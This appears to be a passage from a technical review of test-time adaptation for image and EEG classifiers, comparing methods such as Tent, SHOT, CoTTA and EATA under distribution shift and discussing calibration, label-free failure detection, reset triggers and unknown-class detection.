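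### Facial expressions and brain recordings

In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) trained large vision transformers to recognise seven emotions and tested eight methods on faces from other datasets. The three datasets (AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus) differ in image quality, the people they show and how annotators assigned the labels. Each run has one source and one target, so it tests a single shift. Three of the 12 pairings use the same dataset as source and target. The table summarises the other nine, with changes in accuracy given in percentage points relative to the unadapted model.

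| Method | Mean change | Best | Worst | Pairings harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | +0.6 | +3.5 | −2.4 | 4 of 9 |
| SAR | +0.6 | +3.5 | −2.4 | 4 of 9 |
| T3A | +0.3 | +7.5 | −5.7 | 5 of 9 |
| NOTE | +0.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | 1 of 9 |
| RoTTA | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.1 | 3 of 9 |
| EATA | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.4 | 5 of 9 |
| SHOT | −2.2 | +11.3 | −14.3 | 6 of 9 |
| CoTTA | −5.0 | −1.2 | −11.2 | 9 of 9 |

SHOT produces the largest gain in the study, 11.34 points, when a model trained on FERPlus is tested on AffectNet. When the same model is tested on RAF-DB, SHOT loses 13.91 points. On average, SHOT does worse than no adaptation.

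SHOT gained in all three pairings with AffectNet as the target and lost in the other six. Turnbull and colleagues suggest that SHOT suits noisy targets, and AffectNet's annotators agreed with each other only 60.7 per cent of the time on a sample. But one noisy dataset is weak evidence for a general rule. Class balance could also be the cause, because SHOT pushes its predictions towards an even spread over the classes. That would explain why it lost 23.2 points when RAF-DB was both source and target, with no shift between datasets to correct.

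CoTTA lowered accuracy in all 12 pairings. The study used one learning rate and batches of 16, so careful tuning might reduce these losses. Two groups of annotators may also distinguish fear from surprise differently, which would be a concept shift that a method cannot detect from unlabelled images.

Research on electroencephalography (EEG), the recording of electrical activity in the brain, shows a similar pattern. In *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models*, Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun (2026) tested Tent, SHOT and T3A on four models and five datasets, each with a single shift. Tent and SHOT often lowered accuracy. T3A, which adjusts only the reference point for each class and leaves the weights unchanged, was the most stable but still harmed performance for some combinations of model and dataset. Because the study uses EEG data rather than images, it is at most a warning against expecting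 the methods to work on every kind of data.

### What synthetic corruptions are good for

Natural test sets also have defects. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so that network's score on it is close to zero by design. Moving from one face dataset to another changes the cameras, the people and the labelling rules all at once, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of them.

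With synthetic corruptions, a researcher can change the severity and keep everything else the same. The corrupted images keep the labels of the original photographs, and other laboratories can repeat the test on identical files. Despite their doubts, Taori and colleagues call synthetic shifts a good starting point because they are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image. Agnihotri and colleagues stress the cost of collecting real photographs in bad weather. Much of what researchers know about why methods fail, such as the effect of uneven classes on batch statistics, comes from experiments that are practical only with artificial streams.

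A method that scores below the source model on the standard corruption stream cannot be safe in general, because that stream's large, well-mixed batches and severe covariate shift favour adaptation. It may still be useful in other settings, though. AdaContrast gained less than one point on repeated ImageNet-C but seven on DomainNet-126, and RoTTA was the worst of eight methods on shuffled single frames but did far better than its rivals on video sequences.

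*WISE-ATTA* (2026) treats corruptions and natural shifts as complementary tests, the first of low-level image damage and the second of changes in style and origin. Using both this way is sensible as long as a paper reports them separately.

### How far the premises hold

The first premise holds in part. Corruptions are a fair model of sensor noise and perhaps of snow, but a poor one of fog and night, and gains on them are weak evidence of gains under changes in style, population or labelling. The evidence is also weaker for adapting models than for fixed ones, because few natural tests are continual streams and all of those described here use only classes the source model was trained on.

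A method that improves one network may not improve another. BN adaptation cannot help a network without batch normalisation, and the large gains that teacher-student methods make on older networks mostly vanish on newer ones. EATA and MoETTA improved both networks in the Potpourri tests, so some gains do carry over, but the only way to tell which is to run the method on the network in question.

The third premise is the weakest. Method rankings held fairly well from ImageNet-C to ImageNet-R, where the network was the same and the classes were related, but not on DomainNet-126 or driving scenes. There, the unadapted source model beat most of the methods that had outperformed it on corrupted images.

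## Detecting failure without labels

Researchers used labels to discover that most methods did worse than the source model on the driving streams. An operator has only the images and the model's predictions. Tests done before deployment offer limited reassurance because adaptation has changed the model's weights since then.

High mean accuracy is therefore only part of what makes an adapting model reliable. It should also meet four other conditions:

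- It is at most slightly less accurate than the source model under any condition.
- Its confidence matches its accuracy.
- It does not treat images of unknown classes as familiar objects.
- When it fails, someone can notice in time to act.

### Confidence after adaptation

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80 per cent of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 0.8. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin:

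ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of images in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model labels 100 images with confidence 0.95 and gets 70 right, then labels another 100 with confidence 0.60 and gets 55 right. The gaps are 25 and 5 points, so the ECE is 15 points.

Minimising entropy can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that entropy fell for correct and incorrect predictions alike in vision-language models. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) isolated the images whose predicted class stayed the same after adaptation. Accuracy on those images cannot change, so any extra confidence makes an overconfident model worse calibrated.

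In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), Tent's calibration error on CIFAR-10-C images with Gaussian noise rose steadily and had tripled by the end of adaptation, even though the corruption never changed. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent also grew overconfident on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) found that calibration error tended to increase as methods outperformed the source model, though its own method kept both classification and calibration error low.

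The damage can be much greater on a continual stream. *AETTA* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2024) compared each batch's average confidence with its accuracy. The gap between the two is a lower bound on the batch's ECE. For Tent on CIFAR-10-C, the mean gap was 6.3 points when the model adapted to each corruption separately and 41.1 points when it adapted to all 15 in sequence. An alarm triggered by low confidence would therefore probably miss such a failure.

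### Concentrated predictions

An operator can check without labels whether a model's predictions are concentrating on a few classes. To do this, ASR, the reset method of Lim and colleagues, averages the raw class scores over a batch, converts the averages into probabilities p̂, and computes their concentration:

C = Σᵢ p̂ᵢ log p̂ᵢ

C is entropy with the sign reversed. With ten classes, it is −2.30 if the probabilities are even, −0.69 if two classes split the probability equally, and 0 if one class has all of it. ASR resets part of the model when C rises above its moving average.

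Lim and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.88 between C and accuracy for ETA on CCC-Hard. The formula implies a negative correlation, because C should rise as accuracy falls, so they presumably reported its size or used the opposite sign for C. The correlation was still 0.77 after they removed the largest 10 per cent of scores, so a few extreme values do not explain it. However, they chose ETA on CCC-Hard because it collapses so clearly, and a signal that separates a working model from a collapsed one may be a much weaker indicator of smaller losses of accuracy.

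A real run of one class can raise a false alarm. If a car is driving behind a line of trucks, a correct model's predictions will be as concentrated as those of a model that labels everything a truck. The moving average adjusts if the run lasts, but a false alarm can still occur at the start. Even without such a run, once the average has settled near the usual level of C, ordinary variation between batches will sometimes push C above it.

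Lim and colleagues argue that these false alarms do little harm, and in one test, accuracy improved when they lowered the threshold to allow more of them. About 38 per cent of ASR's resets lowered accuracy over the next ten batches, nearly the same share as for RDumb's fixed schedule. But the average loss was 2.5 points with ASR and 11.6 with RDumb, and recovery took 32 batches with ASR and 214 with RDumb. If the loss shrinks steadily during recovery, a harmful reset causes about 26 extra errors with ASR and 790 with RDumb. False alarms that do so little harm are acceptable when the response is automatic, but not when a person has to investigate each one.

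Concentration can also miss a failure. If a corruption makes the model mistake cats for dogs as often as dogs for cats, C might not change. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that C is also unreliable under severe shifts, when predictions become almost random.

The entropy trigger in RDumb++ looks for sudden change instead. It resets the model when

|H − μ| / σ > k

where H is the current entropy, μ and σ are its recent mean and standard deviation, and k is a threshold. A harmless change in the weather can trigger a reset, while a slow decline may not, because μ moves along with it. Mishra warns that severe class imbalance and wrong pseudo-labels may also make the signal unreliable.

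### Disagreement with the source model

Another option is to keep a copy of the source model and count how often its predicted class differs from the adapted model's. This takes one extra forward pass per image. Lim and colleagues use this disagreement rate to estimate how far conditions have moved from the source data.

Low disagreement also guarantees that adaptation has done little harm to accuracy. If the adapted and source models disagree on 5 per cent of a set of images, the adapted model can be at most 5 percentage points less accurate than the source model on that set, because accuracy can change only where the predictions differ. This bound requires no labels and no assumptions about the stream.

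High disagreement between the source and adapted models can also mean that adaptation is working. On the standard CIFAR-10-C stream, CoTTA's error is 27.3 percentage points lower than the source model's, so the two must disagree on at least 27.3 per cent of the images. An alarm set at 20 per cent disagreement would go off because of this improvement. The same alarm would not go off if both models made the same mistakes, as they might in heavy noise.

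### Estimating accuracy with dropout

AETTA estimates accuracy by checking how stable the adapted model's predictions are. It runs the model ten more times on each batch, each time with dropout, which randomly omits some of the network's intermediate outputs. The average rate at which these runs disagree with the normal prediction is D. AETTA then estimates the error as

error ≈ D · (E / E_max)⁻³

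E is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and E_max is the entropy if all classes were equally common. The second factor corrects for collapse, since a collapsed model may give the same wrong answer with or without dropout.

The table shows how many percentage points several estimates were from the true batch accuracy on the continual CIFAR-100-C stream. The source-agreement estimate measures how often the adapted and source models agree on images slightly altered to expose uncertain predictions.

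| Method | Average confidence | Agreement with source model | Accuracy on labelled source images | AETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 58.3 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| EATA | 76.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 4.2 |
| SAR | 24.1 | 24.9 | 38.2 | 6.7 |
| CoTTA | 36.3 | 19.6 | 46.1 | 6.6 |
| RoTTA | 27.2 | 21.2 | 19.4 | 5.9 |

Tent and EATA failed on this stream, and average confidence was furthest from their true accuracy. The two estimates based on the source model or source data were fairly accurate for Tent and EATA, but much less accurate for the methods that worked. A model can remain accurate on clean images and still misclassify many corrupted ones. Lee and colleagues also estimated accuracy by comparing the model with its previous version, and this estimate was nearly always high.

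AETTA's estimates were less accurate when EATA adapted to each CIFAR-100-C corruption separately. They were off by 20.2 points, compared with 8.2 for source agreement. AETTA's theory assumes that the dropout runs behave like independently trained models and that their confidence is calibrated, apart from the overconfidence the correction is meant to handle.

The correction also assumes that a healthy model's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Suppose a ten-class model is 98 per cent accurate on a batch that contains only two classes, in equal numbers, and D is 2 per cent. E is about 0.69 and E_max is 2.30, so the correction multiplies D by about 37. AETTA would estimate an error of 73 per cent and probably raise a false alarm.

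Lee and colleagues used the estimates to reset the model when accuracy seemed to be declining or fell below a fixed level. This raised accuracy by an average of 11.7 points across six methods, compared with 8.7 for resetting at every true change of corruption. Nearly all the benefit came from Tent and EATA, which gained 36.8 and 48.6 points. CoTTA gained 1.6, but SAR, RoTTA and SoTTA (a method designed to ignore irrelevant images) each lost between 5.0 and 6.0 points. SAR's entropy-based recovery rule did not help EATA.

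### Statistical risk monitoring

None of these signals comes with a limit on false alarms. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) provides one under certain assumptions. Its monitor computes an upper bound on the source model's error on source data and a lower bound on the adapting model's average error since the start of the stream. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a set tolerance, usually 5 points. The bounds remain valid under repeated checking, and in the experiments the probability of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20 per cent.

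Without test labels, the monitor has to infer errors from uncertainty. It flags an image when 1 minus the highest class probability exceeds a threshold. After each update, it runs the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source images and chooses the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. The true error is

error = flagged − flagged but right + unflagged but wrong

where each term is a share of the test images. The monitor replaces "flagged but right" with the corresponding share on source data and drops the last term. If it flags 50 per cent of the test images, and 8 per cent of the source images were flagged but right, it infers an error of at least 42 per cent, before allowing for sampling error.

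This lower bound is valid only if the monitor does not flag correct answers much more often on the test stream than on source data. Any increase must be no larger than the share of errors that the monitor misses. An operator cannot check this without test labels. A long run of one kind of object that the model recognises correctly but with low confidence could break the assumption and cause a false alarm. The guarantee also assumes that the stream's images are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not.

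In the experiments, the assumption held for adapted models at most time steps. On ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than 25 steps for every method in the main comparison. It raised no alarm on clean ImageNet or on satellite photographs, where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. A simpler monitor that used average uncertainty instead of the error raised a false alarm for CoTTA on clean images and missed the failures on a dataset of school portraits.

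Schirmer and colleagues also made Tent collapse by setting a very high learning rate. The model assigned every image to one class, and the monitor raised an alarm soon afterwards. The monitor can still detect collapse when the model is overconfident, because a collapsed model also gets most of the labelled source images wrong, and the new threshold reflects these errors.

The alarm did not go off under severe shifts for T3A and STAD, which adapt only the final classifier. At the start of adaptation, these methods give almost every image a similar uncertainty, so right and wrong answers are hard to separate. The distance from an image's features to the nearest class prototype worked better than uncertainty, so an operator would need to choose a signal that suits the adaptation method.

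An alarm also does not show that adaptation caused the failure. The monitor compares the current error with the source model's error on source data, not with its error under the same corruption. If adaptation raises accuracy in severe noise from 2 to 30 per cent, the alarm should still go off. The alarm therefore helps an operator decide whether to withdraw the system, but not whether to reset it.

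Averaging over the whole stream can delay the alarm in a long deployment. Suppose the source error is 20 per cent, the adapted model matches it for 10,000 batches, and every prediction after that is wrong. The average error passes 25 per cent after another 667 batches, or almost 43,000 images at a batch size of 64. If the failure came after 1,000 batches, the average would pass 25 per cent after another 67. Statistical margins would add to both delays.

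The monitor also takes a lot of compute, because checking 1,000 source images after every update requires as many forward passes as about 16 batches of 64. In the experiments, using only 100 labelled images caused little or no extra detection delay, and Schirmer and colleagues also suggest recalibrating less often.

### Irrelevant images and unknown classes

A deployed model may also receive images that belong to none of its classes. In *SoTTA*, Gong, Kim and colleagues (2023) mixed CIFAR-10-C with an equal number of irrelevant images: other objects from CIFAR-100, handwritten digits or random noise. The table shows a ResNet-18's percentage accuracy on the CIFAR-10-C images alone.

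| Method | No irrelevant images | Other objects | Digits | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| BN adaptation | 78.4 | 76.6 | 75.2 | 54.8 |
| Tent | 81.0 | 74.3 | 71.2 | 52.1 |
| CoTTA | 82.2 | 78.4 | 74.5 | 54.8 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 63.9 | 56.3 | 36.0 |
| RoTTA | 75.5 | 77.7 | 77.1 | 73.6 |
| SoTTA | 82.2 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 80.0 |

EATA is the most accurate method when the test stream has no irrelevant images and the least accurate when the stream includes random noise. BN adaptation is also less accurate than the source model when the stream includes random noise, so corrupted batch statistics are enough to reduce accuracy. SoTTA learns from a small memory of confident images, balanced by predicted class, and updates its normalisation statistics slowly. Its confidence threshold ranges from 0.99 on CIFAR-10-C to 0.33 on ImageNet-C, so a new deployment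 would need its own setting. An adversary can also choose inputs that degrade an adapting model.

Gong and colleagues measured only whether irrelevant images worsen the classification of relevant ones. Yang, Chen and Huang (2026), in *Back to Source*, also test whether the model can tell known classes from unknown ones. Their streams apply the same corruption to both kinds of image, and half of the images come from unknown classes. They measure detection by the AUC, the probability that a random image from a known class gets a higher familiarity score than a random image from an unknown class. Random scores would give 50 per cent. The H-score is the harmonic mean of the AUC and the accuracy on known classes.

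The results below are for a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C at severity 5, averaged over six sets of unknown images.

| Method | Accuracy, no unknown images | Accuracy, half unknown | AUC | H-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 49.8 | 49.8 | 68.0 | 56.4 |
| Tent | 58.1 | 22.4 | 50.9 | 23.8 |
| CoTTA | 50.1 | 49.5 | 64.5 | 54.8 |
| EATA | 59.9 | 52.9 | 67.3 | 57.8 |
| ViDA | 56.5 | 53.0 | 47.9 | 48.4 |
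| DPCore | 61.7 | 54.1 | 76.2 | 62.6 |
| DOCO | 60.6 | 61.5 | 82.7 | 70.1 |

ViDA is more accurate than the source model on known classes, but its detection of unknown ones falls from 68.0 per cent to slightly below chance. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would count this as an improvement. Tent's accuracy depends heavily on which unknown images are used, ranging from 3.8 per cent with textures to 55.3 per cent with one set of objects. The H-score can also be misleading, because a model with 60 per cent accuracy and no ability to detect unknown classes would still score 54.5.

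DOCO, the method of Yang and colleagues, sorts each batch into probably known and probably unknown images. It then learns a prompt that moves the features of the known group towards the mean and spread of the source features, while preserving the similarities between images. The sorting step always makes two groups, even if every image is known, but DOCO's accuracy when there are no unknown images suggests that this does little harm.

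A falling loss does not show that DOCO is recovering the right classes. *Beyond Domain Alignment* (Bian, Luo et al., 2026) gives a counterexample with four classes whose features point north, south, east and west. If a corruption rotates every feature by 180 degrees, the mean, the spread and all the similarities stay the same. The loss is zero, but the model assigns every image to the opposite class. Confidence and the concentration of predictions would also look normal. In the paper's tests of DOCO, updates could lower the loss while making the correct class less competitive for individual images.

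### Scoring detection and recovery

The labels in an existing benchmark are enough to score a failure alarm, as long as the alarm has no access to them. The benchmark could count a failure as starting when accuracy over a fixed window falls below the source model's by a set margin, and as ending when accuracy returns to the source model's level. It could then report five numbers in addition to accuracy.

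| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Detection delay | Images between the start of a failure and the first alarm |
| Missed failures | Failures that end, or last until the end of the stream, without an alarm |
| False alarms | Alarms per 100,000 images while the adapted model is at least as accurate as the source model |
| Recovery time | Images between the alarm and the end of the failure |
| Excess errors | Errors beyond those of the source model during the failure |

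The streams should include cases in which existing signals are unreliable, such as real runs of one class, slow declines, unknown objects and conditions in which the source model also fails. Counting excess errors would allow a fair comparison between a fast alarm that is often wrong and a slow, dependable one, if the count also included errors caused by unnecessary resets.

CIN-C and CCC score only accuracy, but other studies already cover parts of this list. Schirmer and colleagues examine detection delays and false alarms, Lee and colleagues measure the accuracy gained by resetting, and Lim and colleagues measure how long recovery takes. Yang and colleagues add detection of unknown classes, and *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* reports calibration error as well as accuracy. CCC would be a good benchmark for combining these measures, because many methods collapse on it and its steady difficulty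 makes it easier to tell when a failure begins.
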